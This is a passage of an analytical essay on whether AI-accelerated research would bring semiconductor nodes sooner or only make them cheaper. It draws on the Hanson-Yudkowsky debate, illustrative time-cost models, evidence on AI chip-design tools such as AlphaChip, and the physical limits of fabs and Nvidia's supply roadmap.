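To show what faster engineers might do, Yudkowsky offers a calculation that he calls just as naive as extending the old trend. Human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now suppose the researchers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. After it they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of their own time take only 9 months on the calendar, and the 18 months after that take 4.5. The total is

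18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

After three years, computers would be infinitely fast.

Yudkowsky had already written this as an equation in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the time that the researchers have experienced, and *s* the speed of computers. For human researchers, *y* and *t* are the same, and *s* grows as e^*t*. For researchers who run on their own chips, experienced time passes at the speed of the computers:

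d*y*/d*t* = *s* = e^*y*

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a fixed date. The speed is then 1/(*C* − *t*), so it doubles whenever the time left until *C* halves, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches *C*.

We can't tell from the historical record whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or on engineers' working time, because the two have always passed at the same rate for human engineers. Yudkowsky favors the working-time explanation because of what we know about how people develop chips.

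He did not believe the result, and called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". For it to work, everybody would have to run on the chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. Robots and sensors would have to get faster at the same rate, and the technology would have to still be short of its physical limits. He did think the scenario could handle a temporary obstacle, because engineers running 64 times as fast would finish ten years of work in about eight weeks.

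By 2013 he defended only a qualitative version, that once the researchers run on computers, progress would be at least as fast as the old rate. He also no longer expected Moore's law to matter much to rapid AI self-improvement, because he thought an AI system would gain more from better algorithms and from spreading to existing computers than from waiting for a factory to make new ones. So the naive sum is about how faster researchers would affect chip development, and is not a forecast of how AI will develop.

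### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and some of the comments. Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning but still expected major economic change. According to Yudkowsky, he predicted that software copies of human brains could make the world economy double in a month to a year.

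A loop in which each improvement helps with the next does not have to accelerate. Suppose a new design tool makes engineers 10% faster, the better tool they build with it adds another 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Even if the loop never stops, the engineers never get more than about 21% faster than they were at the start.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding. Hanson thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that only a large community can supply. Yudkowsky answered that each of Engelbart's improvements sped up the work too little to produce the next.

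Hanson also called the equation "extremely stark" because it had no term for capital, which even the simplest growth models normally include. For chips, capital would mean factories and equipment. The omission is serious because a chip factory can cost more than $10 billion. Yudkowsky had accounted for capital only by assuming that factories, robots and investors would all speed up together.

More broadly, they disagreed about which evidence to trust. Hanson preferred measurable trends and warned that it is far too easy to invent new theories about things nobody has observed. Yudkowsky appealed to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship can break down when the behaviour behind it changes. In the 1970s, for example, the usual relationship between inflation and unemployment shifted once the US central bank stopped restraining inflation and people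 came to expect it. Similarly, a trend produced by human engineers might not continue if AI did the engineering.

The Lucas critique also applies to Yudkowsky's own rule. The pace of chip progress depends on how fast engineers work and how many a company employs, and managers may change that number when each engineer gets more done. If its engineers became twice as productive, a company could keep all of them or only half, and the equation has no term for this decision.

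### An engineer's view from Intel

Yudkowsky distinguished between engineers who run on computers and engineers who use them. To test the second case, he imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that Moore's law would hardly change, with a doubling every 17 or 19 months instead of 18.

A commenter using the name Jed disagreed. He had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods. He said engineers relied on physical simulations to find which circuits limited a chip's speed, and that available computing power usually limited the quality of these simulations. He estimated that a design cycle could run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how much chip design depended on simulation.

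For manufacturing, Jed was more conservative and assumed that computing power had no effect on process development. Developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not go faster. Since the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, faster design alone would not make the next node arrive sooner. Intel would have little reason to redesign much the same chip hundreds of times as fast. It might instead create hundreds of times as many designs, or try more radical ones.

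He also said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. By this account, Intel had already used a very large gain in computing power almost entirely to design better chips by the usual date, rather than to finish them earlier. This is one engineer's recollection in a blog comment, and he called his estimates quick guesses. But it matches the ITRS estimate that design tools had become hundreds of times more productive by 2009, while new nodes kept arriving about every two years.

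### A shared business plan

Another answer to Yudkowsky is that Moore's law is the industry's shared business plan. If so, companies spend just enough on simulation, staff and equipment to have the next node ready on time. Better research tools would then lower their costs without bringing the node sooner.

Yudkowsky suggested a related explanation in a reply to Hanson. He wrote that if computers had little effect on Intel's research speed, something else must explain the steady doubling. Customers may value each doubling about equally, however fast their computers already are, he suggested, and Intel may spend just enough to achieve a certain improvement. His 2013 footnote about Intel matching its research spending to expectations develops the same idea.

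He also noticed that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chip generations twice as fast. Research took about 17% of Intel's sales, so he thought doubling it would be hard but possible. He inferred that extra people can't make the discoveries in parallel, because later ones build on earlier ones. But Intel might instead have concluded that getting a node earlier was not worth another 17% of sales. If his inference is right, AI that thinks faster would help more than additional engineers could, because each discovery would come sooner. If Intel was avoiding the expense, AI would mainly save it money.

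### Four ways to use the same gain

A simple model can show how much these different assumptions matter. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. Suppose that a company delivers a node every *T* years and that each node doubles the number of transistors. Developing one node costs

*C* = (*c* ÷ *A*) ÷ *T*²

Here *A* is research productivity and *c* is a scaling constant. Because of the square, developing a node in half the time costs four times as much. At the start, *T* is two years and a node costs $2 billion. AI then doubles *A*.

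If the date is fixed, the company still takes two years and spends $1 billion.

If the budget for each node is fixed, the company spends the full $2 billion and finishes sooner. *T*² can halve, so *T* falls from 2 years to 2 ÷ √2 = 1.41 years.

A company might also weigh cost against time. If each year of waiting costs it *v* in lost sales, it chooses *T* to minimise *C* + *vT*. That sum is lowest when saving one more day would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when 2*C* ÷ *T* = *v*. If *v* is $2 billion a year, then before productivity doubles, the best *T* is two years. Afterwards, it is 2 ÷ ∛2 = 1.59 years and the node costs $1.59 billion, so both time and cost fall by 21%.

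Finally, suppose that 1.5 of the two years are fixed physical time, such as processing test wafers and building factories. Only the remaining half year responds to research:

*C* = (*c* ÷ *A*) ÷ (*T* − 1.5)²

If we adjust *c* so that the node again costs $2 billion at the start, and keep the budget fixed, the half year shrinks to 0.35 years and *T* falls only to 1.85 years.

| | Years per node | Cost per node | Spending per year | Transistor growth per year | Growth in ten years |
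|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.00 | $2.00 billion | $1.00 billion | 41% | 32× |
| Fixed date | 2.00 | $1.00 billion | $0.50 billion | 41% | 32× |
| Fixed budget per node | 1.41 | $2.00 billion | $1.41 billion | 63% | 134× |
| Cost of delay | 1.59 | $1.59 billion | $1.00 billion | 55% | 79× |
| Fixed budget, 1.5 years of physical time | 1.85 | $2.00 billion | $1.08 billion | 45% | 42× |

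The same AI tool could therefore leave the growth rate at 41% or raise it to 63%, and research budgets would not reliably show which had happened. When the company weighs cost against delay, each node arrives five months sooner, but annual spending stays at exactly $1 billion.

The last two cases can be combined, so that a company weighs cost against delay and 1.5 years of its cycle are physical work that researchers can't shorten. Its best cycle after the doubling is then 1.90 years, at a cost of $1.59 billion, so the node comes 5% sooner and costs 21% less. The company can take most of the gain as lower cost without any agreement about dates, because there is little time left to save. Even infinitely productive researchers could not get the cycle below 1.5 years, or growth above 59% a year.

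Physical time also makes the largest difference to Yudkowsky's sum. Suppose research productivity doubles with every node, because the researchers run on the new chips. If the first node takes two years, his method would reach infinite speed after 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years. With the rising cost of haste, a company with a fixed budget per node would take 6.8 years, and one that weighs cost against delay would take 9.7. With 1.5 years of physical time in every cycle, no company would ever reach infinite speed, because each node would add at least 18 months. His result therefore depends on his assumption that robots and factories speed up too.

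Yudkowsky proposes a rough way to tell whether a field is limited by thinking or by equipment. A laboratory that closes at night is probably limited mainly by its researchers. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, which suggests that equipment limits their work. Chip research has both limits to some degree, because engineers go home but factories usually process wafers day and night. Yudkowsky adds that companies would invest in faster equipment if it became the main limit, although building it would also take time.

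### What it costs to hurry

The model assumes that faster development costs more. Extra engineers on the same task eventually get in each other's way, and a team that starts a step before the previous one is finished may have to redo it. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) showed that faster development would cost more even without these problems when nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

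Suppose a company has ten possible solutions to a problem, each with a 20% chance of success. If it tries all ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. It can try them all at once and finish in one period, but it pays for ten attempts. If it tries them one after another and stops at the first success, it pays for about 4.5 attempts on average, but may need up to ten periods. Chipmakers had this kind of choice in the early 1990s, when several printing methods were competing to replace the existing one.

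Scherer worked through a harder problem with 60 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. His formula for spreading the attempts evenly gives the following expected costs, in multiples of the cost of one attempt.

| Time allowed | Attempts per period | Expected cost | Increase from halving the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 periods | 7.5 | 22.4 | |
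| 4 periods | 15 | 26.7 | 19% |
| 2 periods | 30 | 36.4 | 37% |
| 1 period | 60 | 60.0 | 65% |

Each halving of a project's time costs more than the one before. Scherer found that completing a project in one period cost about three times as much as spreading it over 25. The ratio was about 4.3 for a company that wanted to be 99% sure of success, and only 1.4 for one that accepted an even chance. Scheduling more attempts in later periods reduced the costs slightly.

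Rushing development raises its cost more when people learn from failed attempts, because a company that tries everything at once can't apply lessons from one attempt to the next. But parallel attempts can also help each other, for example when two teams exchange ideas. Scherer acknowledged that costs might not follow the same pattern in such cases.

These figures come from a calculation, not from observed projects. Scherer thought the real relationship was exceptionally hard to measure, because companies can seldom repeat a research project under controlled conditions. His curve is much flatter than the curve in the four cases above, where halving the time raises the cost by 300%. Haste also raises the cost of real projects for other reasons, so their curves are probably steeper than Scherer's, but the square in the model is a guess.

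The guess affects how much a saving can shorten the cycle. The company with a fixed budget could deliver a node every year if halving the time only doubled the cost, but only every 1.68 years if it raised the cost sixteenfold. In Scherer's example, suppose AI halves the price of each attempt. A company that used to take two periods, at a cost of 36.4, could now try everything at once for 30, finishing in half the time and still saving 18%.

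This seems to favour earlier nodes, but it doesn't explain why companies didn't hurry before. If hurrying were that cheap and delay expensive, they should already have shortened the cycle until it contained little but the time the physical steps take. If they hadn't, something else was probably holding them back, such as their suppliers' schedules. In either case, cheaper research alone would not bring the next node much sooner. It would do so mainly where the cost of hurrying had been the obstacle.

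### When would chips get cheaper but not come sooner?

The "cheaper, not faster" forecast is strongest for a single company that depends on its suppliers. In the case with a cost of delay, the $2 billion node and two years of waiting at $2 billion a year cost $6 billion in total. Once AI has doubled productivity, the company can cut the total to $5 billion by keeping the old date, or to $4.76 billion by moving to the faster cycle. The faster cycle therefore adds only $240 million to the $1 billion saving. If the company would lose more than $240 million by being ready before its toolmakers, it should keep the old date.

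Companies could avoid that loss by all moving to a shorter cycle together. They changed their target in the 1990s, and they could do so again if AI made a shorter cycle attractive to both chipmakers and suppliers. But suppliers have already begun work on the machines for the next few nodes, so a new target would first take effect at later nodes, and the forecast is less certain for the next decade than for the next node.

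Competition could also use up the savings. Scherer found that the more a company stands to gain from success, the more worthwhile it is to try many approaches at once, even though this costs more. If a rival gets the same AI tool, being a year late becomes more expensive. Suppose the cost of delay in the model rises from $2 billion to $4 billion a year while research productivity doubles. The best cycle falls to 1.26 years, so the chip arrives sooner, but each node costs $2.52 billion to develop, 26% more than before, even though researchers are twice as productive. Research would therefore get cheaper only if rivals don't race, or can't go faster because they are waiting for the same machines.

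Companies may also spend the savings on designing many more kinds of chip, as Jed suggested Intel might have done with faster design tools. If each design costs half as much and a company makes twice as many designs, its design budget stays the same and the next node comes no sooner. Customers would get chips better suited to particular jobs, but that benefit wouldn't show up in the node dates or the research budget.

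A company could instead keep the same schedule and improve each node by more. The model rules this out by assuming that every node doubles the transistor count, but recent nodes have increased it by much less. If density rises by 15% every three years, it grows by just under 5% a year. If better research raised the three-year gain to 30%, density would grow by about 9% a year. Today this may be the easiest way for chipmakers to use more productive research, because suppliers wouldn't have to deliver their machines early. However, the machines already on order would have to be able to make the better chip.

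## Which steps of a new chip generation can AI shorten?

Most published progress in applying AI to chips has been in chip design. But companies design chips for the next node while the chipmaker is still developing the manufacturing process and building the factory. If only design gets faster, the node still arrives on the same date.

### From a new transistor to a shipped chip

In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology like A14, the company's next node, build the capacity and raise output. TSMC plans risk production (making early wafers before the process is fully proven) for 2027 and volume production for 2028, so work on A14 must have started between about 2021 and 2024. The basic research is older, since A14 uses the second generation of nanosheet transistors,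 whose gates wrap around thin sheets of silicon.

| Step | Usual time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research on transistors and materials | Often starts ten or more years before production | Spread over universities, consortia and companies |
| Process development on test wafers | Several years | Part of TSMC's operating expenses of about $3.1 billion a quarter |
| A new kind of manufacturing machine | From about seven years to more than twenty (extreme-ultraviolet lithography) | Toolmakers pay first |
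| Building a factory | 2–3 years | About $22 billion each for TSMC's first three in Arizona |
| Designing and checking a leading-edge chip | 18–36 months | Over $400 million |
| First production wafers | Roughly 3–4 months | Over $30 million for a set of 2-nanometre masks |
| Raising factory output | 1–2 years | Lower profit margins at first |

The times for building a factory and raising its output come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The Arizona cost is a third of the $65 billion that Focus Taiwan reports for the first three factories. The chip design figures come from Krishna, Krishna and Chin of the start-up Verkor, who want to automate that work and so have a reason to stress its cost. The time for production wafers is based on an industry rule of thumb of a little over a day per mask layer.

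Chip factory construction times vary widely by country. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* describes a study of about 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. Semiconductor Digest reports more recent figures from Exyte, a company that builds chip factories. A very large factory took about 20 months in Taiwan, while factories typically take 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. TSMC needed about five years for its first Arizona factory, compared with its usual two. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes the extra time to labour issues, rising costs and cultural barriers. So some of the construction time goes to getting permits, finding contractors and learning to work together, rather than to physical work.

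Chip design runs in parallel with the other steps. In a statement quoted by SemiWiki, TSMC said it now works with customers at least two to three years in advance. By July 2026, customers were sending A14 designs for manufacture, a step called tape-out, ahead of schedule. TSMC still planned volume production for 2028, the year it had announced in April 2025. The first tape-outs may have been test chips, but customers evidently weren't delaying the node.

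The date a new chip generation goes on sale depends mainly on the manufacturing process, because a chipmaker can't sell chips until enough of them work. After that, the number it can sell depends on the factories. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre node at the end of 2025, but the node accounted for only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

TSMC's response to the AI boom fits this division. In April 2026 it expected to spend close to $56 billion on factories and equipment that year, and by July it had raised that budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It also asked builders and suppliers to deliver earlier. These steps brought factories forward but did not change the date of A14. By then it may have been too late to change that date, so this doesn't prove that money could never have done so.

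Even on the "cheaper, not faster" forecast, research savings alone would not make chips much cheaper to produce. According to the same accounts, TSMC's operating expenses that quarter, which include research, sales and administration, were about $3.1 billion, or 7.8% of its $40.2 billion in revenue. It spent $15.7 billion on factories and equipment. If AI halved every operating expense, TSMC would save about $1.6 billion a quarter, about the same as if factories and equipment became 10% cheaper.

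### What AI has done in chip design

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed example. It places the large blocks of a chip, such as memories, before other software fills in the small parts. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), placing blocks one at a time and then getting a score based on wire length, part density and wiring congestion. Its developers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that it could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least comparable to a human one on all key measures.

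Three of AlphaChip's developers defend it in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), partly by citing its use at Google. Three generations of Google's AI processor, the TPU, contained 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4. It beat another on 15 and lost on 1. The remaining blocks were ties. Outsiders can't check this comparison, because the vendors' licences forbid publishing it.

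Goldie and colleagues objected that the critics' first test gave AlphaChip no practice on earlier chips, too little computing power and too little training, and used outdated manufacturing technology. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues responded with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since extended). They used Google's pre-trained model, ten times as many processes to collect experience, twice the suggested training and designs for a 7-nanometre process. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an old method that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Annealing gave shorter wiring in seven of nine cases and a better overall score in six, while AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six of the nine. On the larger designs, layouts by human experts were mostly better than AlphaChip's.

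AlphaChip also needed far more computing than the other methods. For one processor design, Cheng and colleagues put its computing time at about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for a commercial program.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Kahng was also the senior author of a rival placement method. *Nature* investigated the original paper and in 2024 published an addendum that, according to the developers, upheld it. The critics reply that the full data and code were still unavailable in November 2025. Google's chip designers presumably had good reasons for using the layouts, but the public tests give little support to the claim that AlphaChip beats older methods.

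The dispute hardly matters for when a chip is finished. Human experts needed less than 12 hours for each test layout. A real project repeats this step many times, but it is still a small part of the 18 to 36 months. By the developers' own timeline, Google taped out the three TPUs in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Both intervals were 13 months, although the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25. Three dates are limited evidence, but they suggest that any gain was a better chip or less work for engineers rather than an earlier tape-out.

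AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on an earlier stage of design. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select which ones to keep. For a future TPU, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. According to DeepMind's technical report, the standard software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve's change therefore probably didn't improve the finished chip, although finding such savings early helps engineers.

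More ambitious systems try to do the whole design. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an AI agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours the agent wrote the circuit description, tested it, corrected errors and produced a layout ready for manufacture. The target clock rate was 1.6 gigahertz, and the design reached 1.48. On a standard benchmark, the processor would be about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

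This is the company's own claim, and no factory has made the chip. The layout uses an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process and measures 70 by 70 micrometres. A large AI processor can cover about 800 square millimetres, over 160,000 times the area. The design was also unusually easy to check, because the processor had to follow a published instruction set and the agent could compare it step by step with an existing simulator. For a new kind of processor, engineers would first have to build a reference model and check it.

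The second version of Verkor's chip-design agent took 80 hours to design an accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that the first version was weak at reasoning about a chip's architecture and timing, and needed a very precise specification. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), Mohammed of Western Washington University kept engineers involved, especially in finding errors. His agents designed two small processors at very little cost, using around a million tokens (units of text) for each.

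If these methods work for commercial chips, their main benefits would be lower cost and more designs, since a product now needs large sales to justify its own chip. But Krishna and colleagues note that checking the design often takes over half of the budget. At that share, a $400 million design would still cost more than $200 million even if AI made everything else free. Companies also won't check less just because a design was quick to write, since a mistake can mean paying for new masks and waiting months for new wafers.

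### AI in process development, masks and yield

Engineers develop a manufacturing process by choosing settings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow, then processing some wafers, measuring the result and adjusting. A leading-edge wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a change to one can spoil another. Engineers can test a few steps separately from the rest in days or weeks, but they eventually need wafers that have gone through the whole sequence.

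AI can reduce the number of attempts needed to find settings for a manufacturing process. In *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research had engineers and algorithms compete to find settings for an etching process, charging them for each attempt. The engineers made faster progress at first, while the algorithms made the final adjustments at much lower cost. When an expert began and an algorithm finished, they reached the target at half the cost of the expert alone.

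The gain was lower cost. Needing fewer attempts could also bring the date forward, if engineers would otherwise have made the extra attempts one after another. But the wafers were simulated and the task covered only one step, while a real process has hundreds that have to work together. The algorithms also did badly at the first attempts, which matter most when the technology is new.

AI can help with the calculations for lithography masks. Light blurs the fine pattern on a mask, so software has to work out which distorted shape will print the intended one. Nvidia said in 2024 that TSMC was putting its cuLitho software into production for this work. Nvidia claims that cuLitho makes the calculations 40 to 60 times as fast by moving them to graphics processors, and that generative AI then doubles the speed. Most of the gain would therefore come from the hardware, which Nvidia sells, rather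 than from AI.

Nvidia also said that a mask that used to take two weeks to compute could be ready overnight. If a chipmaker needed ten mask revisions in a row, this would save at most about four and a half months. The actual saving is probably smaller, because engineers can process other wafers while they wait.

AI could help production most directly by raising yield, the share of chips that work. Software can sort images of defects and look for the machine that causes them. If it raises the yield of a new process from 60% to 80%, the factory gets a third more working chips from the same wafers, so each chip costs less. If the chipmaker was waiting for 80% before starting volume production, it can also start earlier.

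Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because chipmakers keep their yields secret. There is much less public evidence from 2025 and 2026 for manufacturing than for design. In its prepared remarks of July 2026, TSMC credited productivity gains with raising its factories' output, but it mentioned AI only as a source of demand for chips. TSMC may well use AI in its factories without telling investors, so the omission is only weak evidence that AI's effect on manufacturing is small.

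### New designs without a new node

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and AI reduces this to 6. The company still has to wait for the next node before it can manufacture the chip, but it can start the design 18 months later. This is valuable for AI processors, since the designers will know more about the models the chip has to run. Or the company can use the time saved to bring out several designs on the node it already uses.

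Such designs can add more computing performance than a new node does. TSMC expects A14 chips to be 10% to 15% faster than its 2-nanometre chips at the same power, and nearly 20% denser. Google's third TPU could do two to four times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's V100, a widely used graphics processor, according to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk. The TPU was faster, even though Google made it on an older node, because it was designed specifically for the calculations that AI models need most.

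A company can specialise its chips this way only once, and later gains are likely to be smaller. But even a 25% improvement each year would nearly double performance over the three years between nodes. AI chip companies already plan to release new products every year, so faster design would fit their schedules. TSMC also improves its processes between nodes. In 2029, a year after A14, it plans to introduce A13, which makes chips over 6% smaller and lets customers reuse their A14 designs.

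Memory limits what better processor designs can achieve. Asterisk reported that even the most efficient AI models spent 40% of their training time moving data to and from memory. If a new design doubles the speed of calculation but leaves memory unchanged, the other 60% shrinks to 30%. Training then takes 70% of the original time, which makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. The measurement is a few years old, but the reason to improve memory along with the processor still applies.

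### Better software, better chips and more chips

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. It could improve AI software, improve chip technology, or use robots to build more chips. Each can form a feedback loop, because better software or more computing power lets the AI do more research. The delay in the loop is shortest for software and longest for building chips.

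A developer can use a better algorithm in the next training run, which takes months at most, and some software improvements need no training. A better chip for an existing factory now takes 18 to 36 months. Even if AI made the design work almost instant, making the masks and processing the first wafers would still take several months. A better node takes five to seven years, although chipmakers work on more than one at a time. Making more chips of an existing kind requires a new factory, which takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output.

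Software could therefore improve a great deal before AI had any effect on the next node. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives roughly even odds that the software loop would make progress accelerate. It gives higher odds, better than even, that AI would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's progress happening ten times as fast, with the number of transistors on a chip growing a million-fold in four years. That would take 20 doublings, one about every two and a half months. A leading-edge wafer takes longer than that to go through the factory, so with today's manufacturing methods, chipmakers couldn't learn from one node before starting the next.

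Forethought's forecast concerns the average across many fields, so it could hold even if chips lagged behind. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to move faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. It also argues that experiments might slow progress less than they do now, because AI could replace some with simulations, put enormous effort into choosing and analysing the rest, and eventually use robots to run many more. For chips, the first two would reduce the number of test wafers, and robots would mainly help to build factories.

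### How much of a cycle is physical?

In a rough estimate, a chipmaker whose researchers need no time to think still has to process test wafers, build a factory and run the first production wafers. It can build the factory while it runs the tests, so only the longer of those two steps counts toward the total time.

Chipmakers don't publish how many rounds of test wafers they need in sequence. The short estimate assumes eight rounds of six weeks each, with the factory giving test wafers priority. The long estimate assumes ten rounds of three months each. Estimates for building the factory range from 20 months, Exyte's figure for Taiwan, to three years, TSMC's upper figure.

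| | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Test wafers | 12 months | 30 months |
| Factory, built at the same time | 20 months | 36 months |
| First production wafers | 3 months | 4 months |
| Total for one node | 23 months | 40 months |
| Per cycle, with two nodes under way at once | 11.5 months | 20 months |

The last row reflects how chipmakers work now. Each node has a lead time of five to seven years and a new one arrives about every three years, so chipmakers have roughly two nodes in development at any time. The fixed physical time is then about 1 to 1.7 years of today's three-year cycle. The 1.5 years assumed earlier for a two-year cycle is in the upper part of this range. If researchers were infinitely fast and companies wanted to use all that speed, new nodes could arrive about two to three times as often as today.

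The number of test rounds is the weakest part of the estimate. Twenty rounds of three months would take five years, the lower end of TSMC's entire lead time, so ten may be too few. However, a company could produce its first chips sooner by starting with a small output in an existing factory. TSMC is already converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Large quantities would still have to wait for new factories.

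Simulation and robotics would each have to improve a lot to lower the range, and they would work best together. The next table shows the physical time per cycle if simulation replaced half of the test rounds, if robots halved the time to build a factory, and if both happened.

| | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 11.5 months | 20 months |
| Half as many test rounds | 11.5 months | 20 months |
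| Factory in half the time | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| Both | 6.5 months | 11 months |

Better simulation alone saves no time in these cases, because building the factory takes longer than the tests. It would save time if the chipmaker used an existing factory or built one in advance. To replace whole rounds of wafers, a simulation would have to predict rare defects and how hundreds of steps affect each other. If a defect ruins only one chip in a hundred, an engineer may need many real wafers to discover it, and a simulation can't include a defect that nobody knows about.

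Robots would have to connect the machines as well as put up the building. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large factory can contain 2,000 machines, with an average of 50 connections each for power, gases and other supplies. Other companies make those machines, and they would have to work faster too. Still, halving the construction time may not always require robots. Going by Exyte's figures, an American factory built as quickly as the one in Taiwan would be ready 18 months sooner.

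## Do AI companies' roadmaps set a pace in the same way?

The AI industry has no joint roadmap like the ITRS. The nearest equivalent is the release plan that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, publishes years ahead. Suppliers and data-centre builders base investments on it. Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also set dated goals, but so far these mostly guide the companies' own research.

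The table compares them on the features that gave the chip roadmaps whatever influence they had.

| | ITRS | Nvidia's release plan | AI developers' goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measure | Line width, bits per chip | Nvidia's own product generations | Benchmarks that no company has agreed to meet |
| Common document | Written jointly by the industry | Written by Nvidia | None |
| Suppliers who must be ready together | Makers of tools, masks and materials | Makers of memory, substrates and packages, and data-centre builders | Only for computing capacity |
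| Spending tied to a date | Yes, often at the supplier's risk | Yes, partly under contract | Yes for data centres, less clearly for research |
| Legal basis | Research act of 1984 | Ordinary supply contracts | No protection for a joint slowdown |
| After a missed date | A later edition moves it | Nvidia changes its plan | The company changes its plan |

### Nvidia's yearly releases

In October 2023 Nvidia published a roadmap with new AI products every year. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* reports that the company extended the plan to 2027 in June 2024 and to 2028 a year later. "Our company has a one-year rhythm," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera*. Nvidia introduces a new processor design only about every two years and releases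 an improved version in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), so the schedule is a little less demanding than it sounds.

Publishing the plan also informs competitors, and SiliconANGLE (2025) called it unusual for a technology company to share so much. According to *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Huang shared it because customers plan data centres years in advance and have to set aside capital, choose sites and find electricity before the chips exist.

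Dates matter so much to these customers because the sums involved are large. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion. Land, power and the building account for $15 billion to $17 billion of this, and most of the rest pays for computing equipment.

Suppose a data center costs $55 billion, including $16 billion for the site, and the cost of capital is 10% a year. If the chips come a year late, the empty site costs its owner $1.6 billion. If the chips come on time but the site is a year late, $39 billion of equipment sits idle, which costs $3.9 billion, and Nvidia will have released better chips by then. A builder therefore needs a believable delivery date for the chips and has good reason to finish the site a little early.

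The plan is just as important to suppliers, because Nvidia gets much of its yearly improvement by using more of what they make. The Next Platform gives these figures for the processors due in 2026 and 2027. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and the figures here are for low-precision calculations. The values per rack can be calculated from the others.

| | Rubin (2026) | Rubin Ultra (2027) | Increase |
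|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips per package | 2 | 4 | 2× |
| Petaflops per package | 50 | 100 | 2× |
| Memory per package | 288 GB | 1 TB | about 3.5× |
| Packages per rack | 72 | 144 | 2× |
| Petaflops per rack | 3,600 | 14,400 | 4× |
| Memory per rack | about 21 TB | about 144 TB | about 7× |

Each chip performs 25 petaflops in both years, but the later product has twice as many chips in each package. Nvidia can therefore release a much faster product every year, even though TSMC introduces a new node only every three years. But the later product also needs new racks and about seven times as much memory per rack, and memory makers have to have a newer version of that memory ready by 2027.

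Some suppliers have committed to dates. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer of substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the system. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, with production due to begin in the second half of 2027. Nvidia is also working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL to expand their capacity.

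An agreement with Nvidia should protect Kinsus better than the roadmap protected the toolmakers that were ready for the 300-millimetre wafer before their customers were. How much better depends on what Nvidia has to pay if it needs fewer substrates than expected.

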